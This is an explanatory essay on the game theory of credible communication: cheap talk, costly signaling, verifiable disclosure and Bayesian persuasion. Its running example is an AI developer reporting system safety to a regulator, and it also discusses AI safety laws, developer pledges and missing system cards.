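# Cheap talk, costly signaling, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion: what makes a sender's statement credible

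## The common setting, and what cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk, costly signaling, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion are four game theory models of the same situation. One party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the first wants to influence the action, sometimes regardless of what the fact is. Examples are a job applicant and an employer, or a company and the authority that licenses its products. Each model is used to work out when the second party has good reason to believe the first. The answers differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a message costs anything to send, whether it can be false, and whether the sender can commit in advance to how it will report.

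### The approval example

A developer has built an AI system, and a regulator must approve or refuse it. The *state* is whether the system is safe or unsafe. The developer is the *sender* and knows the state from testing the system. The regulator is the *receiver* and must decide without knowing the state. Game theorists treat a developer with a safe system and a developer with an unsafe one as two *types* of sender, because the regulator cannot tell them apart.

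Before it hears anything, the regulator believes the system is safe with probability 0.3, which is its *prior*. It gains 1 from a correct decision (approving a safe system or refusing an unsafe one) and 0 from a mistake. If it believes the system is safe with probability p, its expected gain is p from approving and 1 − p from refusing, so it approves when p is at least 0.5. The developer gains 1 from approval and 0 from refusal, whether or not the system is safe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty.

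If the developer stays silent and the regulator has only its prior to go on, it refuses every system and is right 70 percent of the time. A message can change this by moving the prior to a *posterior*, the probability that the regulator holds after the message. Suppose a safe developer sends a certain message with probability x and an unsafe developer sends it with probability y. By Bayes' rule the posterior after that message is

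0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7y).

The posterior depends on which types would send a message, not on its wording. A message that only safe developers send raises the posterior to 1, and a message that both types always send leaves it at 0.3.

The regulator therefore must predict how each type behaves, and each type must predict how the regulator will respond. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which these predictions are correct, neither party can gain by changing its own strategy, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to a message that no type sends in equilibrium, because the formula would divide by zero, so the regulator may hold any belief after such a message.

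### Why the developer's word is worth nothing here

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines its subject as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". A bare statement by the developer that its system is safe meets all three conditions. The developer gives up nothing and commits to nothing by making the statement, and the regulator cannot check it.

Suppose that some such statement did win approval. Developers with safe and unsafe systems would both make it, since each gains 1 from approval and loses nothing by making the statement. The posterior would then stay at 0.3 and the regulator would refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

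A cleverer code does not help the developer. Each type sends the message most likely to win approval, so in equilibrium every message that is sent must have the same chance of approval. If that chance were above zero, the posterior after each of these messages would have to be at least 0.5. But the posteriors, weighted by how often each message is sent, must average to the prior of 0.3, which is impossible if they are all at least 0.5. The developer's payoff is therefore 0.

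It is 0 even when the system is safe. In that state the developer and the regulator want the same outcome, and the developer could bring it about by truthfully saying that the system is safe, if the regulator believed it. But a developer with an unsafe system would say exactly the same thing.

The conflict of interest causes the trouble, and changing a single payoff can remove it. Suppose approval of an unsafe system now gives the developer a payoff of −1, perhaps because accidents follow and it has to pay for them. The prior, the regulator's threshold and the messages are unchanged, and the messages still have no direct effect on payoffs. A developer with an unsafe system now prefers refusal (0) to approval (−1), so it has no reason to call the system safe. The regulator can therefore believe the developer's report, and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

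Farrell and Rabin make the same comparison with a job applicant and an employer who has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If the applicant would be unhappy in the wrong job, she says which one suits her and the employer believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. They call a claim *self-signaling* when the speaker wants it believed if and only if it is true. They also think the common scorn for cheap talk rests on a confusion. The words don't directly affect anyone's payoff, but the listener's response does, and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful.

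Even with aligned interests, honest reporting is never the only equilibrium. Suppose the regulator ignores every message. The developer then loses nothing by saying the same thing in both states, and if it does, the regulator is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to deceive them. On their view, a listener may disbelieve a message but won't refuse to understand it. This seems right for a regulator and a developer who both speak English, but it doesn't resolve the original approval example, where the only problem is that the regulator doesn't believe the developer.

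### Partly shared interests

Many disagreements are milder than the one in the approval example. An adviser may want somewhat more of something than the decision-maker does, while both agree that the right amount depends on the facts. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what cheap talk can achieve in such cases.

In the version that lecturers usually teach, the state t can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Let t measure how safe a system is, and let the regulator choose a number y, which sets how widely the developer may release the system, instead of approving or refusing it. The regulator wants y to equal t, and its loss is (y − t)². The developer wants y to equal t + b, and its loss is (y − t − b)². Both parties know b, the developer's *bias*.

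When b is above zero, exact reports are not credible. If the regulator believed every report, a developer with a system of safety t would report t + b and get exactly the release it wanted. Discounting doesn't help, because if the regulator subtracts some amount from every claim, the developer will add the same amount back. But Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the regulator responds only to a few coarse messages, the smallest possible exaggeration may be too large to benefit the developer.

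Take two messages, "low" for states below some cut-off c and "high" for states above it. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that t lies between 0 and c, and its best choice is the midpoint, c/2. After "high" its best choice is (1 + c)/2. For the developer to use the messages as intended, it must prefer "low" just below the cut-off and "high" just above it, so at the cut-off itself it must be indifferent. Its ideal release there is c + b. Squared losses are symmetric, so indifference requires c + b to lie exactly halfway between the two releases on offer:

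c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4,

which gives

c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the developer can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". (This 0.3 is a point on the safety scale, unrelated to the prior in the approval example.) The regulator responds with a release of 0.15 or 0.65, respectively. A developer whose system has safety 0.25 would ideally like a release of 0.35. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is "above 0.3", which leads to a release 0.30 above its ideal. The truth leads to a release 0.20 below its ideal, so the developer tells the truth. At a safety of 0.35 the ideal release is 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so the developer truthfully says "above 0.3".

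The split is lopsided because of the bias. With a cut-off at one half, a developer right at the boundary would always say "high". *Lecture 24* (Ball, 2025), a class transcript published by MIT OpenCourseWare, solves this by lengthening the upper interval until its midpoint is so far above the boundary that the developer there no longer prefers to say "high". Good news is therefore vaguer than bad news, since "above 0.3" narrows the state only to an interval of length 0.7, while "below 0.3" narrows it to one of length 0.3.

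Three messages would be too many at this level of bias. The indifference condition must hold at every boundary, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. *Module 4* of Jiang's lecture notes (2025) gives the general solution, which implies that N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three. At most three intervals fit when b = 0.05, and at most seven when b = 0.01. Once b reaches 1/4, not even two fit, and cheap talk conveys nothing. At b = 0 the limit disappears and full revelation is an equilibrium, because the developer then wants the same release that a fully informed regulator would choose.

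Both parties gain from the more informative equilibrium. With b = 0.1, the regulator's expected loss is about 0.083 under babbling and about 0.031 in the two-message equilibrium. The developer's expected loss is higher than the regulator's by b², or 0.01, so it falls from about 0.093 to about 0.041. If the developer always told the exact truth and the regulator believed it, the developer's loss would be only 0.01. Before learning the state, the developer would therefore prefer to be unable to lie. After learning the state, it wants to exaggerate, and because the regulator knows this, both lose part of the possible gain.

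Crawford and Sobel proved the interval pattern for a much wider class of preferences than squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect steps in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

It leaves open which equilibrium the parties will play, since babbling remains possible at every level of bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An equilibrium passes if the sender with the lowest state would not prefer to prove its state. The rationale is that a sender known to exaggerate upwards should be believed when it reports the lowest state. At b = 0.1, a developer with t = 0 has an ideal release of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, and it would rather reveal its state and get 0, so babbling fails the test. The two-message equilibrium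 passes because it gives the developer 0.15, which is closer to its ideal than 0.

A sender whose preferences do not depend on the state can still convey some information, provided there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either of them. Praise for both would be uninformative, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it has no stake in the ranking. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. However, the seller is exactly indifferent between the two rankings, and Wolitzky doubts whether such equilibria would survive small private changes in the sender's preferences.

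Laboratory experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact predictions. In a 1995 study by Dickhaut and colleagues, reviewed in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), senders passed on more information when their interests were closer to the receivers'. But Cai and Wang found in 2006 that senders revealed more than the model predicts and that receivers trusted them too much. The zero in the approval example therefore depends on senders who lie whenever lying benefits them and receivers who expect them to. Real people may do better, though trusting receivers are also easier to exploit.

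### Four sets of assumptions

Talk may not be perfectly cheap, because senders may be averse to lying or face audits and penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of a scale. In cheap talk, lying costs the sender nothing, while in verifiable disclosure, the model of Grossman and Milgrom, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Fréchette and colleagues add a second scale, the probability that a sender must follow a reporting rule announced before it knew the state. When that probability is one, their framework becomes Kamenica and Gentzkow's Bayesian persuasion. Spence's costly signaling replaces words with acts whose cost depends on the sender's type.

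| Model | Does the message cost anything? | Can it be false? | Is the reporting rule fixed before the state is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | Yes | No |
| Costly signaling | Yes, and the cost differs between types | Yes, since either type can take the act if it pays the price | No |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | No, but the sender can withhold facts | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | No | No, the sender must report the test result as it came out | Yes |

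## Costly signaling: acts that only some senders find worth their price

A developer with an unsafe system can call it safe as easily as anyone else can, so the statement is not evidence of safety. An act can be evidence if it is harder or more expensive for the unsafe developer, and such an act is called a *costly signal*. Spence (1973) developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* for job applicants, who cannot prove their ability to an employer but can show how much education they have.

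### Spence's example

In Spence's example, two groups of workers apply to one employer, who cannot tell them apart. Each member of Group I produces 1, and each member of Group II produces 2. Applicants choose their level of education, y. Reaching that level costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education does not affect what anyone produces. The employer pays applicants what it expects them to produce.

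Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least y* belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I. It then offers a wage of 2 to applicants with at least y* and 1 to the rest. Applicants choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage.

A member of Group I earns 1 without education. With it he earns 2 and pays y*. He stays uneducated if

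1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

A member of Group II pays only half as much, so she acquires the education if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

At any requirement between 1 and 2, the two groups choose differently and the employer's belief proves correct. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which the receiver can tell the types apart because they act differently. At y* = 1.5, for example, a Group II worker keeps 1.25 after paying for her education, while a Group I worker who copied her would keep only 0.5.

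The employer learns as much at a requirement of 1.1 as at 1.9, and the extra education is wasted. Yet nothing in the model lowers the requirement. An employer who believes 1.9 is necessary never sees an applicant with 1.1, so never finds out that 1.1 would have been enough.

Separation can also leave every worker worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Under separation, a Group I worker gets 1, and a Group II worker keeps 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 because y* is above 1. The Group II worker still cannot gain by skipping her education, because the employer would take her for a Group I worker and pay her 1.

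Able workers (Group II) can gain from signaling when they are scarce. If 70 percent of applicants belong to Group I, the average wage without signaling is only 1.3, while at y* = 1.1 a Group II worker nets 1.45 after signaling costs. This gain comes at the expense of Group I, whose wage falls from 1.3 to 1. Spence accepts that sorting may benefit society by putting people in the right jobs, but his example has only one job, so sorting there only shifts income from Group I to Group II and uses up some of it in signaling costs.

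The same market also has *pooling* equilibria, in which both types act alike and the employer learns nothing. In some of these, both types pay for education. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the employer assumes that applicants with less education than y* belong to Group I and that those who reach y* are an average mix of both groups. It therefore pays 1 to applicants below y* and 1.5 to the rest. If y* is below 0.5, both groups find the education worth buying. Spence concludes that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information, and even when education costs both groups the same. An employer therefore learns nothing from an applicant's expense alone, and also has to know whether a less able applicant would have paid.

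A difference in cost is not quite enough either, because the signal must be available in a suitable amount. If applicants could acquire only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too little to deter Group I, and three would deter Group II as well.

### Diplomas and job applications

Educated workers earn more, but that doesn't show that employers treat education as a signal, since schools may also teach useful skills. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) separate the two explanations using the exit exams that some American states require students to pass before they receive a diploma. Students who barely pass and students who barely fail should be about equally able and have had much the same schooling, but more of those who pass hold the diploma. If employers rely on the diploma as a signal, the students who barely passed should earn more.

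In school and earnings records from Florida and Texas, the diploma had little effect on earnings. In the working-paper version, Martorell and Clark (2010) could reject a premium of 8 percent in each state, and one larger than 5 or 6 percent when they combined the two. The estimates rule out an effect as large as the much wider earnings gap between all workers with diplomas and all workers without them, but not a premium of a few percent, which would still matter to a worker. The comparison is a good test of whether a certificate raises earnings for students near the pass mark. It does not show whether years of schooling or a university degree signal ability, and employers may have ignored the diploma because they could judge these workers in other ways.

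Written job applications provide better evidence of signaling. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short projects and attach a written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because they took effort and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

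Language models then let applicants tailor proposals with almost no effort. Employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and the proposals no longer predicted successful completion of the job. Among applicants who used the website's own AI writing tool, those who made less effort tended to send the more tailored proposals.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without signaling. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Employers were better off by less than 1 percent, because lower wages made up for the lower quality. These figures depend on their model of the market, whereas the collapse in the value of tailoring appears directly in the data. Spence's condition predicts that collapse, because the signal stopped working once weak applicants could produce it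 as easily as strong ones.

### A costly act in the approval example

Suppose the developer can offer a court-enforceable guarantee to compensate anyone its system harms. The guarantee is expensive if the system is unsafe and cheaper if it is safe. The regulator approves the system if the developer offers the guarantee and refuses it otherwise.

Approval is worth 1 to either type. A developer with a safe system will offer the guarantee if it costs at most 1, and a developer with an unsafe system will decline if it costs at least 1. Let the costs be 0.4 and 1.2. The safe developer gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while the unsafe one would end up with −0.2 and prefers refusal. Since the system is safe with probability 0.3, the developer's expected payoff before it learns the state is

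0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

It got 0 under cheap talk. The regulator now always decides correctly, compared with 70 percent of the time on its prior alone. Unlike Spence's workers, neither type of developer loses from the signaling, because without it the regulator would refuse everyone. If the prior had been 0.6, the regulator would have approved everyone without a signal, and introducing the guarantee would have made both types worse off.

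Suppose the guarantee costs the unsafe type only 0.8, below the threshold of 1. If the regulator approved every system that came with a guarantee, all unsafe developers would offer one, and the posterior would fall back to 0.3. In the informative equilibrium, safe developers always offer the guarantee and unsafe ones do so with probability 3/7, which makes the posterior exactly 0.5. The regulator is then indifferent and approves 80 percent of the guaranteed systems, which makes unsafe developers indifferent about offering a guarantee. The developer's expected payoff is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12. But the regulator is right only 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as if it had refused everyone, so it gains nothing here from a guarantee that costs the unsafe type more than the safe type but still less than 1.

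An act that costs both types the same cannot help either party. To separate them, it would have to cost at most 1 and at least 1, so exactly 1, which would cancel the safe developer's entire gain from approval. This rules out gifts to charity and advertising campaigns, however large. Game theorists call such spending *burned money*.

Burning money can work if the types gain different amounts from being believed. Suppose an unsafe developer expects to withdraw its system soon after approval, so approval is worth only 0.5 to it but still 1 to a safe developer. Burning 0.6 then separates them, because the safe developer keeps 0.4 and the unsafe one would lose 0.1. If approval were worth less than 0 to the unsafe developer, it would have no reason to lie, and talk alone would be enough. Kartik cites a result of this kind by Austen-Smith and Banks, who added burned money to Crawford and Sobel's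 model. In that model, senders in different states want different actions, and full separation becomes possible if the sender can burn enough.

### Penalties for lying

A penalty for false statements turns an ordinary sentence into a costly signal, because the expected penalty for saying "the system is safe" then depends on whether it is. Let L be an unsafe developer's expected penalty for making that claim, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The claim separates safe developers from unsafe ones if L is at least 1. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.3, more than the 0.18 it got from the guarantee, because a safe developer pays nothing and an unsafe one does not lie. In Spence's model, by contrast, even high-ability workers bear the cost of the education they use as a signal.

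The approval example allows only one lie, a big one. Kartik examined what happens when senders can also tell small lies. In his model, the state is a number from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the receiver to overestimate it. The cost of a false claim rises at an increasing rate with its distance from the truth, so a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing. In the equilibria he describes, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it. If a sender told the truth, the receiver would assume the claim was exaggerated and underestimate the state.

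Senders in low states still reveal themselves, since each state has its own inflated claim. Senders near the top run out of higher claims to make, so they share the highest ones, and separation is never complete. Stiffer penalties bring claims closer to the truth, while very weak ones leave heavy exaggeration and many senders sharing the highest claims. This suggests that safety reports written under mild penalties will be somewhat too rosy but still informative, except about which of the best-sounding developers is the best.

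California and New York have both passed laws against false statements by AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids *frontier developers*, which train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Large* frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

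New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same prohibition and exemption. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The exemption partly fits the theory, because it keeps the cost of speaking low for a developer that says what it believes. But it also gives an insincere developer a defense, which lowers the penalty it should expect.

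The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to a California Legislature Assembly analysis. Another analysis from the Legislature describes the penalty as applying to large frontier developers, although the prohibition also covers smaller ones. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

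A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Suppose a false statement about risk lets such a company release a model earlier and earn an extra $5 million, or 1 percent of its annual revenue. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to catch the lie. The original $10 million fine would have deterred it if the chance of paying were at least one half. In the approval example, L has to reach 1, but the present fine makes L at most 0.2 for this lie.

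Fines are only part of what a liar risks. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations to the state's attorney general, which makes discovery more likely, and a company caught lying may lose customers, staff and the trust of other regulators. These losses could easily exceed $1 million. If large developers' statements about catastrophic risk are credible because of what the developers would lose by lying, most of that credibility must come from these other losses rather than from the fines.

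### Pledges and sacrifices by AI developers

AI developers also try to show their intentions through acts and promises. The hidden type is then the developer's sincerity, meaning its willingness to give up profit for safety when the two conflict, rather than the safety of one system. As before, an act is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere developer would have found it too expensive.

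*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms, and the last column of the table applies Spence's condition to each.

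| Mechanism | Examples for AI | When an insincere developer pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment | Promises to test and evaluate models | When it expects to break the promise and will suffer for doing so |
| Sunk costs: a price built in from the start | Licensing requirements, testing facilities | When it finds the requirement harder to meet; a flat fee costs both types the same |
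| Installment costs: a price that falls due in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers | When the checks would expose or prevent something it wants to do |
| Reducible costs: a price paid at once that later conduct can offset | More interpretable models | When only a developer that uses them for safety recovers the outlay |

One of the brief's case studies is the release of language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to the brief, Anthropic delayed its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief describes the delay as an installment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a hasty race.

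The delay probably lost Anthropic publicity and investment, and an insincere developer would have lost them too. But a developer that cared about slowing the race would have valued the delay for its own sake, so it would have lost less on balance. That makes the delay some evidence of sincerity. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a developer whose product was not ready, or that lacked the computers to serve many users, would also have lost little by waiting.

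The delay also did not commit Anthropic to waiting the next time, though some observers apparently inferred a lasting policy from that one costly act. A critical post summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and then releasing models at the frontier. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and being told that it did not and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

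A more recent sacrifice is harder to interpret. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before others had similar capabilities. Withholding a model forgoes sales, but a weaker model would have sold less, so a developer that exaggerated its model's abilities would have lost less by withholding it. Withholding is therefore poor evidence of capability. It is somewhat better evidence of concern for safety, though an insincere developer might also have held the model back to avoid blame for attacks, and the announcement itself was good publicity.

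Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance meets the condition better. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of the model, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. A developer indifferent to these uses would have lost the same business by refusing and gained only a better reputation. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that the company objects to those uses, but little evidence of how it would treat a dangerous model of its own.

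Anthropic had committed to holding back more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In CSET's terms, it had tied its hands. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral commitments. Atlas Daily reported that it did so because of competition, and that it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI on its own. The argument has some force, since a developer that stops alone loses its position while the others continue, and the public may be no safer. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the AI companies had created the race themselves. He said that all of them give in to the incentives, and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

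The removal shows that the promise was a weak signal, because an insincere developer could have made it expecting to drop it once it became expensive to keep. It does not show that the promise was insincere, since a sincere developer could also have dropped it after coming to believe that pausing alone was useless. Dropping it brought criticism and some loss of trust. Spence limited his model to senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy. AI companies return to the market with each new product, so the loss of trust may be substantial. But it deters them from breaking a promise to pause only if it outweighs the profit from not pausing, which grows with competition.

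California's SB 53 changes this calculation only slightly. It requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and forbids lying about compliance. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An insincere developer therefore risks a fine if it secretly breaks a promise, but not if it openly withdraws the promise before it becomes inconvenient.

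## Verifiable disclosure: why silence can reveal bad news, and when it does not

A developer may hold evidence that it cannot fake, such as test records that the regulator can check. Under verifiable disclosure, the developer can withhold this evidence but cannot lie about what it shows. Milgrom modeled this situation in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) with a salesman who knows more about his product than the customer does.

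The salesman's commission rises with the amount the customer buys, so he wants the customer to think well of the product whatever its quality. He may report or conceal each piece of data he has, but he cannot misreport any, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law requires truthful advertising. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published it the same year in an article on warranties.

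### How silence unravels

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality or say nothing. The buyer guesses the quality, and the seller wants the guess to be as high as possible.

If the buyer learned nothing from silence, they would guess the average quality, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it, which leaves 1, 2 and 3 among the silent, with an average of 2. A seller with a 3 then gains by proving it, which lowers the average to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 proves it too. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and the buyer guesses 1. This reasoning is called *unraveling*.

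Milgrom's proof is shorter. Any seller can prove its true quality, so in equilibrium buyers never guess below it. A buyer who follows Bayes' rule guesses correctly on average, so overestimating some sellers would mean underestimating others. Since no seller is underestimated, every guess must be exactly right. A vague report doesn't help the seller, because a buyer who hears "at least 3" will assume 3.

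In the approval example, a developer with a safe system proves that it is safe and wins approval. A developer with an unsafe system has no such proof, so the regulator refuses approval. The regulator therefore always makes the right decision. Because the proof costs nothing, the developer's expected payoff before it learns the state is 0.3, compared with 0 under cheap talk and 0.18 with the guarantee.

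### When silence has an innocent explanation

The argument requires the receiver to know that the sender has the evidence. Ronald Dye studied what happens without that knowledge in 1985. Suppose the seller has no evidence half the time, and the buyer cannot tell when. Sellers without evidence have an average quality of 3 and must stay silent. If sellers who know that they have a 1 or a 2 hide among them, the buyer's guess after silence is

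(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 2.57.

Here 0.2 is the probability that the seller has evidence and that it shows a 1 or a 2. A guess of 2.57 is higher than either value, so sellers with this evidence stay silent. A seller with evidence of a 3 still prefers to show it.

Unraveling goes further when the seller is more likely to have evidence. Once that chance exceeds five in six, a seller with a 2 discloses it. A seller with a 1 keeps hiding it as long as there is any chance that a silent seller has no evidence. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove for a broad class of preferences that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the receiver is unsure whether the sender knows anything. What stays hidden depends on the sender's motives. In their model, a manager who only wants a high share price hides the worst news and discloses moderately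 bad news, while one whose interests are close to those of investors does the reverse.

In the approval example, this uncertainty hurts honest developers. If half of all developers with safe systems lack proof, silence lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability that a system is safe to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so the regulator refuses approval. The developer's expected payoff falls to 0.15. The regulator is right 85 percent of the time, and all its mistakes are refusals of safe systems.

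Disclosure also has to place little burden on the seller. Suppose proving quality is as bad for the seller as lowering the buyer's guess by 1 point. Sellers with a 1 and a 2 can then both stay silent in equilibrium, because the buyer guesses 1.5 when a seller is silent, and a seller with a 2 would net only 1 by proving it. If the burden were below 0.5, the seller with a 2 would still prove it. For an AI developer, the burden could include staff time and the risk that a detailed account of a dangerous ability will help competitors or criminals.

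Finally, the sender must gain from revealing the truth about itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies bargaining situations in which it does not. A buyer who proves exactly how much she values a product lets the seller charge that amount, which leaves her no gain from the purchase. Her silence is therefore not evidence that she is hiding bad news.

The buyer may still gain by revealing a little about her value. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the product costs nothing to make. If she reveals nothing, the seller's best price is 0.5. If her value is below 0.5, she can prove only that, and the seller will cut the price to 0.25. If her value is higher, she stays silent and still pays 0.5. Ali and colleagues show that many patterns of partial disclosure can be equilibria in such settings.

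A yes-or-no decision by the regulator can also remove the gain from disclosure. In the approval example, if the prior probability that a system is safe is 0.6, the regulator can approve every silent developer, so a developer with a safe system gains nothing by proving that it is safe.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unraveling in the laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not report a false one. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher.

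The main sessions had 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in anonymous, changing pairs. Some kept the same role, and others changed roles at random. One group got feedback after every round, including the true number and the receiver's guess.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
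| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average true number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Same guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Same true number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

If unraveling were complete, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 after silence. But in the groups without feedback, most senders with a 2 stayed silent, which was the better choice because receivers guessed above 2.2 on average after silence.

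The receivers knew that silence was bad news but made the costly mistake of underestimating how bad, partly because they thought senders reported middling numbers less often than senders actually did. The same person could be shrewd as a sender but naive as a receiver. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce the receivers' losses, and their guesses did not improve after they saw a summary of how often senders in their session had reported each number. Only feedback on each round had a clear effect, and it had almost closed the gap by the last 15 rounds.

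A regulator has more reason to be suspicious than a student in a guessing game, but it rarely gets this kind of feedback. It may learn what a developer left out only years later, or never.

Disclosure outside the laboratory is also incomplete. Jin and colleagues cite work by Bederson and others finding that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades unless they had to. This alone does not show that diners were naive, since some restaurants may have had other reasons not to post. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo provide better evidence about receivers. They found that film studios tended to withhold weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences did not fully infer the lower quality.

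### Missing system cards

AI developers describe the tests they have run on a model, and the risks they found, in a report called a *system card* or model card. Several important models have come out without one. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. According to Nolan (2025), the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

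A developer may publish no report because it ran no tests, did not finish them, or thought a report unnecessary. A missing report therefore does not always mean that the developer found the worst, as it would if unraveling were complete. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 had no report because it was not a frontier model. xAI's silence is harder to excuse because the company said it had evaluated Grok 4, so it cannot claim that it had no results to report.

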